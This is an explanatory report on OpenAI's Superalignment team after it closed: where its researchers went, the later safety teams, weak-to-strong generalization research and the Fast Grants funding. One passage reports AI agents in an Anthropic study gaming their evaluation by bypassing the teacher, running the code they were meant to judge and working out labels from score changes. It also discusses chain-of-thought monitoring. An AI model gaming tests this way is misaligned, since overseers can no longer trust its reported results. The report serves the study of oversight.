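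The researchers' ability to find other jobs did not protect their research. Those who left could take what they knew, but not OpenAI's models or unpublished code. Most went to Anthropic, including Leike, Burns, Kirchner and Izmailov, so much of the team's expertise came to depend on another AI company's priorities.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI first gave Superalignment's responsibilities to Schulman, according to Gizmodo. His existing team adjusted language models after their initial training to turn them into usable assistants. The choice fitted OpenAI's plan to combine alignment research with product development, and Schulman was interested in alignment. But he left for Anthropic within three months. Stanford HAI says he worked on aligning language models there and was particularly interested in scalable oversight. He later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

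OpenAI had therefore lost two heads of alignment by the end of August 2024. It is unclear who took over from Schulman.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left next, in October 2024, according to a timeline by Gizmodo. The team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. A couple of months later, Rosie Campbell heard that it would close. The team worked mainly on policy, so its closure did not directly reduce technical alignment research, but it left OpenAI with fewer people whose main job was to consider whether the company was ready for the systems it was trying to build.

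In September 2024 Altman announced a group called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. It was probably not Superalignment's successor, though Gizmodo thought it seemed to be. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from the company, about keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team had only seven employees, too few to replace Superalignment's research programme.

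OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026, less than a year and a half after creating it. The company moved the seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". It had also kept Superalignment's staff when it disbanded that team.

OpenAI still has an alignment group. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, online in August 2026, describes a team within the group that studies whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. The team also works on auditing and on improving alignment more generally. This work is close to Superalignment's original aim of helping people supervise systems they cannot fully check, but there is no public figure for the group's size or its share of OpenAI's computing power.

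OpenAI has also recruited senior safety specialists from outside. TechYes' *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro left an AGI safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee makes recommendations on safety decisions across OpenAI's projects. It can question how the company uses its researchers, but it does not run its own research programme.

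### Did integration help or weaken safety research?

OpenAI's broader argument for integration is that researchers learn faster when they work close to products in use. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, made this case in early 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. He also said that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. But he meant research in general, so most of that computing power could have gone to making models more capable.

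Chain-of-thought monitoring is the best evidence for OpenAI's position. The company's job advertisement describes monitors that check for misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Safety researchers need access to those runs, and they are more likely to get it if they work closely with the people training the models. The work has also had senior support. Baker and Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, both co-wrote a December 2025 paper on measuring how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. A separate team might have produced the same paper without getting its method used.

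Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, also acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he thought people focused on AGI safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized". He described a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. If he was right, the papers OpenAI published after 2024 only partly reflect what its safety researchers wanted to do.

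When the team closed, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company had probably abandoned its commitment to safety. Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on AI capabilities if alignment no longer needed them, he reasoned, but they instead left perhaps the best place in the world to work on safety. Six days later Leike announced that he would continue the same research at Anthropic, so he gave up less by leaving than Salib supposed. His resignation is good evidence that he expected to do better work elsewhere, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety altogether.

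Later reports support the narrower complaint that long-term research had trouble competing with products. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who had led development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, left in January 2026 to pursue research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". Tworek was not a safety researcher, so his departure suggests that the pressure affected many kinds of exploratory work. Alignment research without an immediate use would have been particularly vulnerable because it also had no lasting team or leader to argue for it.

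That month, Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). She had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in mental distress, a safety problem in products already on the market. Integration should favour this kind of work, but OpenAI still lost the person leading it to a rival.

Integration therefore seems to have worked best for safety methods that OpenAI could apply to its current models. It gave researchers less protection when the company's other goals conflicted with theirs. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on models reasoning in text that people can read. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several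 safety experts were alarmed, less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. It is unclear how much say OpenAI's monitoring researchers had in the decision to use looped transformers.

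## Did the Superalignment team's research directions continue without it?

Weak-to-strong generalization, the Superalignment team's best-known research direction, kept growing after OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. It is also the easiest to trace, because later papers still build on the simple experiment, scoring method and code that the team published.

### How the experiment works

If a superhuman AI system wrote a million lines of complicated code, the people supervising it could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. Their feedback would contain mistakes, and a system trained on that feedback might learn them.

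Nobody had such a system to test in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. For each task they did three training runs:

1. **Weak teacher:** They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. **Strong student:** They trained a large model on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
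3. **Strong ceiling:** They trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Large models learn a great deal from their initial training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also judge to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the teacher only needs to show the student which task to do, and the student can then do it better than the teacher, which it couldn't if it merely copied the teacher.

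The team measured this with the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student closes 18 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so it recovers 0.6 of the gap. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

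The measure can make a small improvement look large. If the ceiling were only 62%, a student that scored 61% would recover half the gap while beating its teacher by one point. A high score is therefore more impressive when the gap is wide.

### What the team found

The team used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. The first was answering questions with two possible answers, which the team had adapted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles.

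The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use these predictions to train assistants such as ChatGPT, so this task was the closest to real alignment work.

| Task | Gap recovered with basic training | Most successful change | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
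| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training through intermediate models | Better results, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but less of it in chess.

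The confidence loss made the biggest difference. In training, the loss is the penalty a model tries to reduce. Normally the student pays a penalty only for disagreeing with its teacher, but the team added a second penalty for moving away from its own best guess. In simplified form:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with the teacher + α × departure from the student's own best guess

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the student's own prediction gets. Suppose the teacher labels a comment harmless, but the student gives it a 90% probability of being harmful. Basic training pushes the student towards the teacher's answer. With a large enough α, the student keeps its own answer and can learn the task without learning the teacher's mistake.

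But if the student is wrong, the same penalty reinforces its error. That is probably why the confidence loss slightly hurt the performance of smaller student models, whose predictions were less reliable.

For chess, the team worked up from a small model to a much larger one in several steps, using each model to train a slightly larger one. This improved the chess results but helped only a little on the language questions in early tests, and not at all on reward modelling.

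The weak result on reward modelling matters most for alignment. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 70%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to only 61%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research. They described their methods as proofs of concept because none worked in every setting.

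They also found that students can learn a bad teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the teacher's labels should copy it perfectly and recover none of the gap. Where the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse before seeing every training example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct answers, which human supervisors of a superhuman system would not have.

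Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. The team had expected that extra capacity might make copying easier, so the result was an encouraging surprise.

### How much did the research grow?

Outside researchers began studying weak-to-strong generalization before the team closed. A paper applying the method to image models appeared in February 2024, two months after the original paper. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), a theoretical analysis, was posted on 24 May, a week after news of the closure. Work on it had presumably begun while the team still existed.

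This work was unusually easy to continue elsewhere. The method works with any pair of models, including small ones that anyone can download, and needs no human labellers. A university group could run an experiment with a few GPUs.

The figures below give a rough idea of the growth. They count papers with "weak-to-strong generalization" in the title, with or without hyphens, found through a search and in the reference lists of four later papers: *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025).

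| Year | Titles found |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 |
| 2025 | 18 |
| First half of 2026 | 3 |

These figures are minimums. The 2026 figure is especially incomplete because reference lists can only include earlier work, so it is not evidence of a decline.

The number of titles found in the search doubled from nine in 2024 to 18 in 2025, but AI research was also growing quickly. MoClaw, an AI company, counted 17,635 AI preprints in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025, an average increase of about 31% a year. Growth at that rate would have produced about 12 titles in 2025, so the actual number was about 50% higher.

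That correction may be too small. MoClaw's latest annual growth figure for one of its three categories was 78%, and at that rate, nine papers would become 16. And if the search missed five papers from 2024 and none from 2025, weak-to-strong research grew only about as fast as the 31% average. The count is good evidence that this research did not stall, but weaker evidence that it grew faster than AI research as a whole.

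Estimates of the number of people working on it, however, suggest a decline. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time workers, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated 2 to 20. The ranges overlap, and Arb Research, which produced the 2025 review, said it had spent only about two hours on each entry. But Nora Belrose was the only person listed in both reviews. The 2025 list was short and did not include Leike, Burns or the several Google DeepMind researchers named in 2024.

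The two measures may both be right, because the reviews looked for AI safety research, and the research direction grew partly through the many newer papers that had other aims. Some were pure theory, and others used weak models to make strong ones cheaper to train. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on the reasoning of much weaker ones. This recovered close to 94% of the improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced, at a fraction of the cost, which is useful to any AI company, whether or not it worries about superhuman systems.

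### Later studies

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), a university group, found an important limit on the original result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They studied teachers labelling data unlike their own training data. For example, a model trained on scans from one hospital may make more mistakes on scans from another hospital's machines. Human supervisors could have a similar problem, since a superhuman system's work might be unfamiliar as well as difficult.

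With basic training, the student often performed worse than its weak teachers. If a teacher scored 60%, the student scored 57% and the ceiling was 90%, the fraction of the gap recovered would be −0.1. In that case, the student's extra knowledge would not have protected it from bad labels.

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and adjusts how much the student relies on each during training. It outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. The method works when some teachers are more reliable than others, but it would help much less if they all made the same mistake, as human experts sometimes do.

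Other researchers worked on stopping students from copying wrong labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that removing doubtful labels also tends to remove hard questions, which the student needs to practise. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the selection of questions. In tests of three model families on two sets of mathematics problems, the method recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which the student trains on its own prediction instead of the teacher's label when it already seems to know the answer.

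In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the five authors, Leike and Kirchner, had also worked on the original paper.

The study used two freely available models, a teacher and a student with about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, much like the reward modelling task on which the OpenAI team had done worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap.

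Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results on a forum. Within five days they had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison with the two researchers was uneven. The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would total 112. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. More importantly, the agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see how much of the gap each recovered, which let them choose methods that happened to suit the test data.

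Tests on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another top method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. According to the technical account, this method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, well below the best result, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore does not show that the best method fails at scale, but it is a reason to doubt that success on small models will carry over to larger ones.

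Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but it may have missed subtler ones.

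### Does the experiment resemble supervising superhuman AI?

Burns and colleagues raised two of the main objections themselves. The first is that a superhuman model might learn to give its supervisor's answer even when it could give a better one. Such a model will probably have been trained on vast amounts of human writing, and could be very good at predicting what a person would say, errors included. The large models in the OpenAI experiments had no comparable exposure to small models' mistakes, so copying those mistakes may have been unusually difficult for them.

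The team suggested checking this with human teachers, by seeing whether the results were similar when eight- or nine-year-old children supervised the strongest current models. Jeon's and Wen's groups both kept using AI models as teachers, so their results do not resolve this objection.

The second objection is that the student may already have seen people do the task well. GPT-4's training text almost certainly contained science questions similar to those in the tests, with good answers. A superhuman system might know things that no person has ever written down, which a weak teacher could find much harder to bring out.

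The team partly answered this objection with a separate experiment, in which it used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to teach models whose initial training had used images without any labels. The models did much better than AlexNet, which suggests that a weak teacher can bring out some knowledge that a model has only implicitly. But people can recognise a dog in a photograph, so the task was still well within human ability.

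*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds evidence from hundreds of model versions saved at different stages of training. Students began to outperform their teachers only after enough initial training. This fits the theory that a student succeeds by using what it learned in that initial training. The result does not show whether a student could use knowledge missing from its training text.

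Critics also objected to the tasks. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye argued that earlier studies had relied on questions with two possible answers instead of practical alignment problems. Ye's group tested the three subjects in the title, and students again outperformed their teachers. This result answers that objection well, but people can still judge whether a comment is toxic, so it doesn't address the harder problem of judging superhuman work.

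Improving how models train on weak labels may also have limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analysed two common approaches: training the strong model directly on the weak model's labels, and having the strong model improve those labels first. Under standard assumptions, both leave some error that an ideal method could avoid, although that method might need too much computing power to be practical. The result supports looking for new methods but does not show that weak supervision must fail.

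In Anthropic's study, the agents improved their methods by repeatedly checking the performance gap recovered, a score that can be calculated only with the correct answers. No such score would be available for work that people cannot judge. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hoped that a method that worked across many subjects with known answers could later help on those without them. That is plausible, but people would have to trust the method on those subjects without being able to test it directly.

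*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a newer approach, in which the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of supplying labels or final judgements. This can be an easier task, since a student who could not write a proof might still notice that one step does not follow from the last. In tests on reasoning and alignment, the strong model kept improving over repeated rounds of training on these criticisms. The method still depends on the weak model identifying the errors that matter, but it brings weak-to-strong generalization closer to another of the Superalignment team's main interests, using AI to help evaluate AI.

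### The team's other research directions

The team's other work had more varied outcomes. Sometimes the same people continued the research with a new method, and sometimes the method stayed in use after they stopped working on it.

| Research direction | Who has continued it | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written critiques | OpenAI and outside researchers | The method and some of the people |
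| Sparse autoencoders | Anthropic and others, with related tools | The question, but often with different methods |
| Automated alignment research | Anthropic | The goal and some of the people |
| "Superalignment" as a field | Outside researchers | Mainly the name |

**Model-written critiques** are a form of scalable oversight. One model produces an answer, another points out possible mistakes, and a person decides whether the criticism is right. This can save a lot of effort because checking a specific complaint is usually easier than finding the problem. A programmer might take an hour to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to confirm that line 40 divides by zero.

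Leike co-wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which OpenAI published in 2024. Another author, Maja Trębacz, was still working on the subject at OpenAI in 2025. Trębacz said in a talk at the San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 that an OpenAI model now reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

This is the clearest case of OpenAI continuing to use one of the team's methods. The method also had an obvious commercial use, which supports the company's argument for integrating safety research with its other work. But developers' reactions are a limited test of safety, because they show whether people found the model's comments useful, not whether the model missed serious bugs.

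*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* shows that researchers outside OpenAI were still working on the approach in June 2026. In that paper, a weak critic helps train a stronger model, whereas OpenAI had mostly wanted capable critics to help people.

**Sparse autoencoders** are tools for interpreting the internal activity of a neural network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and French text, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features and represents the network's activity using only a few of them at a time. Ideally, legal language and French would each get a separate feature. Safety researchers could then look for features connected with deception or other dangerous behaviour.

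Leo Gao led OpenAI's work on applying sparse autoencoders to GPT-4, which the company published in June 2024, after the team had closed. By late 2025 he was leading OpenAI research on the same question, how to understand neural networks, but with a different method. Sparse autoencoders are used to interpret a network that has already been trained, whereas the newer project trained networks with far fewer connections so that they would be easier to understand from the start.

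Researchers elsewhere were also changing their methods. According to Apolo, an AI company, Anthropic used transcoders in its March 2025 work on tracing a model's reasoning, where researchers had previously tended to use sparse autoencoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder describes a network with a small number of active features, but it learns to reproduce what part of the network does to its input. The 2025 safety review lists another group that had stopped trying to reverse-engineer a whole model and turned to simpler tools for specific safety problems.

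These changes had little to do with OpenAI's decision to close the team. Several groups outside the company were already working on sparse autoencoders before the closure, and they had scientific reasons to try other methods. Someone looking only for new sparse autoencoder papers from OpenAI could mistake a change of method for a loss of funding.

**Automated alignment research** was the Superalignment team's central goal. The 2024 safety review still listed it as an OpenAI research direction, with the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time workers, but the first person it named was Leike, who had already left. A year later, Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda.

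Anthropic has gone furthest in public towards the original goal. Its weak-to-strong study tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents train other models to reduce ten common kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery. Their best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

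This addresses one weakness of the earlier study, in which the method Anthropic tried on a larger model made no clear difference. But the agents were again improving scores on existing tests. Choosing what to test and noticing when a good score is misleading may be harder to automate. Wen and colleagues expected designing reliable tests to replace generating ideas as the main constraint on alignment research.

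The word "superalignment" also spread beyond OpenAI. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) uses it for its own research programme, and Beijing has a Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Neither is a continuation of the OpenAI team. The shared name is evidence that the team influenced how people describe the problem, but it is weak evidence about whether the team's particular projects survived.

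### Would the research have grown without the team?

Much of this research began before OpenAI formed the team in July 2023. By 2018, researchers had proposed having AI systems debate or criticise each other's answers, and OpenAI had published work on model-written critiques in 2022. Gao, Leike, Sutskever and Jeff Wu helped write a 2023 OpenAI study that used language models to explain individual neurons. The idea of aligning a slightly superhuman system and using it to align a more capable one was also several years old.

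Weak-to-strong generalization also had precedents. Machine learning researchers had long studied how to train models on unreliable labels and how to use one model to train another. The confidence loss closely resembles a technique from 2004. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, later a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar test of oversight called sandwiching. In this test, non-experts try to get good work from a model that has more knowledge of a subject than they do, and experts then check the results.

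The title count makes the direction look newer than it was because it does not distinguish new research from old research under a new name. Some papers that use the phrase might have appeared anyway under a heading such as "learning from noisy labels".

Still, the team probably had a substantial effect on weak-to-strong generalization. In most earlier studies of teacher and student models, the student was not much more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues focused on a very wide gap and connected it to the supervision of superhuman AI. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used three of OpenAI's own benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues used the OpenAI team's measure of success and compared their results with those of its original method. Someone might have developed a similar experiment without the team, but researchers would have been less likely to agree on the same one so quickly.

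Some of the later growth may also have come from funding OpenAI promised before the team closed. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for outside research on aligning AGI, with applications due by February 2024.

The case for the team's influence is weaker for its other research directions. Model-written critiques had an immediate use in checking code, and sparse autoencoders already had strong support outside OpenAI. Automated alignment research depended mainly on more capable AI. The agents in Anthropic's study could plan and run experiments for days with little guidance, which the models of early 2024 could not do. Even with all the computing power OpenAI had promised, the Superalignment team would probably have had to wait for better models to run the same study.

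## What happened to outside researchers funded by the Superalignment programme?

In December 2023, alongside its first results on weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI offered outside researchers $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for work on aligning superhuman AI. It appears to have honoured these grants after closing the Superalignment team in May 2024, but there is no sign of a second round.

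### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. University groups, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing power and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the research half directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it.

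Applicants did not need experience of alignment research, and OpenAI said it particularly wanted people working on the subject for the first time. It asked for short applications by 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks. It expected grantees only to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end.

Much of the money may have come from outside OpenAI. Aschenbrenner, who wrote that he had made the programme happen, thanked Schmidt for his support. A commenter on a forum post by Yadav said that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. If the commenter is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. OpenAI had also already planned to spend some of the money on alignment. In a talk that month, Burns mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI then cancelled them and moved the money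 into the grants.

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 proposals, or just under 2%. If it spent the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range. If every applicant had asked for only the $100,000 minimum, the requests would have totalled about $270 million.

The number of proposals is only a rough guide to how many people the programme drew towards alignment, because one person could take part in several applications and a team could share one. Some applicants already worked on the subject, and others may have lost interest after OpenAI rejected them. If each unsuccessful proposal took two working days, together they took about 23 years of one person's work.

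### Did OpenAI pay the grants?

The clearest evidence that the grants outlived the team is a University of Virginia press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). It was published on 18 September 2024, four months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and announced that the computer scientist Yu Meng had a $200,000 Fast Grant and would "soon" begin the project. He planned to study how AI can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data made by people with data made by AI.

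OpenAI had probably chosen Meng's project in the spring. According to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight*, the institute's Zhiyuan Li and Princeton's Sanjeev Arora received a joint award in April 2024, a month before the team closed. The September announcement is useful because Meng had not yet started, and a project with no staff at work and no results would have been among the easiest for OpenAI to cancel.

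Acknowledgements in papers are weaker evidence. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) credits the Fast Grants, but it first appeared in March, about a month after applications closed, so most of the research must have been done before the grant. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, appeared in May, the month the team closed. In July, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledged a Superalignment grant to co-author Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford. None of these papers shows whether OpenAI paid every instalment.

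No recipient appears to have complained publicly of an unpaid grant. Some might have kept quiet because they hoped to work with OpenAI again, but if OpenAI had generally failed to pay the 50 grants, many universities would have noticed and it would have been hard to hide. FTX's grantees discussed their unpaid grants publicly within days of its collapse. OpenAI also still had plenty of money, and cancelling the grants would have saved it little.

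### The recipients

The people below are the grantees named in university announcements or acknowledgements. They are probably not typical, because universities are more likely to publicise their professors' grants than independent researchers are to publicise their own.

| Recipient | Award | Subject | Other funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng, Virginia | $200,000 | Learning from imperfect supervision | Unclear |
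| Zhiyuan Li, TTIC, and Sanjeev Arora, Princeton | Unclear | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | Unclear |
| Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan | Unclear | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | US National Science Foundation, and a graduate fellowship for Lang |
| Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford | Unclear | Technical AI governance, among others | Stanford Data Science |
| Chien-Ju Ho, Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000, probably a Fast Grant | Weak supervision | Unclear |

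Ho's award came from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* from Washington University in St. Louis. The award's size and subject fit those of the Fast Grants.

Most of these recipients, like the professors who lost FTX grants, had a salary or another funder. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, for example, also had support from Microsoft, Google and the National Science Foundation. Graduate fellows, like the students FTX funded, were more exposed to a loss of funding.

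It is harder to establish whether they still work on alignment. In 2025, when Meng made Forbes's list of notable people under 30 in Asia, a UVA Engineering article again described his research as alignment and mentioned the Fast Grant. But the article reused a quotation from the 2024 press release, so it is poor evidence of what he was doing a year later. For the others, the public record of the grants stops in 2024. They may well have continued, since Li and Arora were already studying machine learning theory and could take up weak-to-strong generalization without changing fields, though they could also leave it just as easily when the grant ran out.

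The clearer loss for recipients was contact with the people who had chosen them. OpenAI had promised to invite grantees to an online discussion group with its own researchers and to arrange office hours. At least five of the 18 people it credited with the grants announcement, including Aschenbrenner and Leike, had left by the end of August 2024. The remaining staff may have kept the discussions going. These mattered more to the newcomers OpenAI had set out to recruit than to established professors, because newcomers had fewer other people to ask.

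The roughly 2,650 rejected proposals are almost impossible to trace because applicants rarely announce a rejection. Some of the weak-to-strong papers from 2024 and 2025 may have begun as one of these proposals. FAR AI, the non-profit behind the Inverse Scaling Prize, lists a grant to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs (*Grantmaking*). The money came from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant. Tomlin's project is the sort of work OpenAI had asked for, but nothing public shows whether he had applied there. FAR AI considered only researchers nominated by established experts, which would have excluded many of the newcomers OpenAI had turned down.

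### Was the fellowship renewed?

OpenAI said the student fellowship would last one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue the programme if it went well. It does not seem to have continued it, since its grants page still listed the February 2024 deadline in April 2025.

The next comparable offer came two years after the first awards. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship, which it called a new pilot programme, without mentioning the Superalignment Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026). It provides a stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, but runs for less than five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. It also covers a broader range of subjects, including privacy and the misuse of current systems. A student whose Superalignment Fellowship ended in mid-2025 would have waited more than a year for this one to start, and it lasts less than half as long.

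OpenAI publicised the new fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported on the safety teams the company had closed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI had probably planned the programme before the article appeared, despite the suspicious timing, since it had already arranged office space in Berkeley and an outside organisation to handle applications.

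Other funders offered money or computing power in the meantime. Schmidt continued to support the field after the Fast Grants through his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, which started its own AI safety programme for academics. Siebel School's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* reports that OpenAI supplied access to its models for Kang's project, while the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. These credits are useful to a professor with a salary but do not cover living expenses.

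### The Alignment Project

The largest new source of grants for this kind of research was the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others later joined, bringing the total to £27 million, and the project awarded its first grants shortly afterwards, in February 2026.

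| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10M | £27M (about $36M) |
| Applications | About 2,700 | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 50 | 60 |
| Success rate | Under 2% | At most 7.5% |
| Average award, if all the money was spent | $200,000 | £450,000 (about $600,000) |

The UK AI Security Institute chose projects more slowly than OpenAI had. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff assessed every submission, shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals.

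Before the new backers joined, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the project needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. It then received £12 million, £1 million less than his lower estimate, but 41 shortlisted projects still got no grant. Either the funded projects cost more than Irving had expected or some of the others looked weaker on closer inspection.

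The awards covered a much wider range of subjects than the Fast Grants, which had concentrated on the Superalignment team's interests. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behaviour, and whether designers can influence that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. Other work is closer to Superalignment's original problem. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by John Duchi on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

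None of this shows that the same people moved from one programme to the other. A recipient whose one-year grant began in mid-2024 would have run out of money at least seven months before the Alignment Project made its first awards.

### Paying into someone else's fund

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). This was a fifth of the total funding, enough for about 12 average-sized projects. If the commenter was right about Schmidt's share of the Fast Grants, it was also more than OpenAI had put into those grants.

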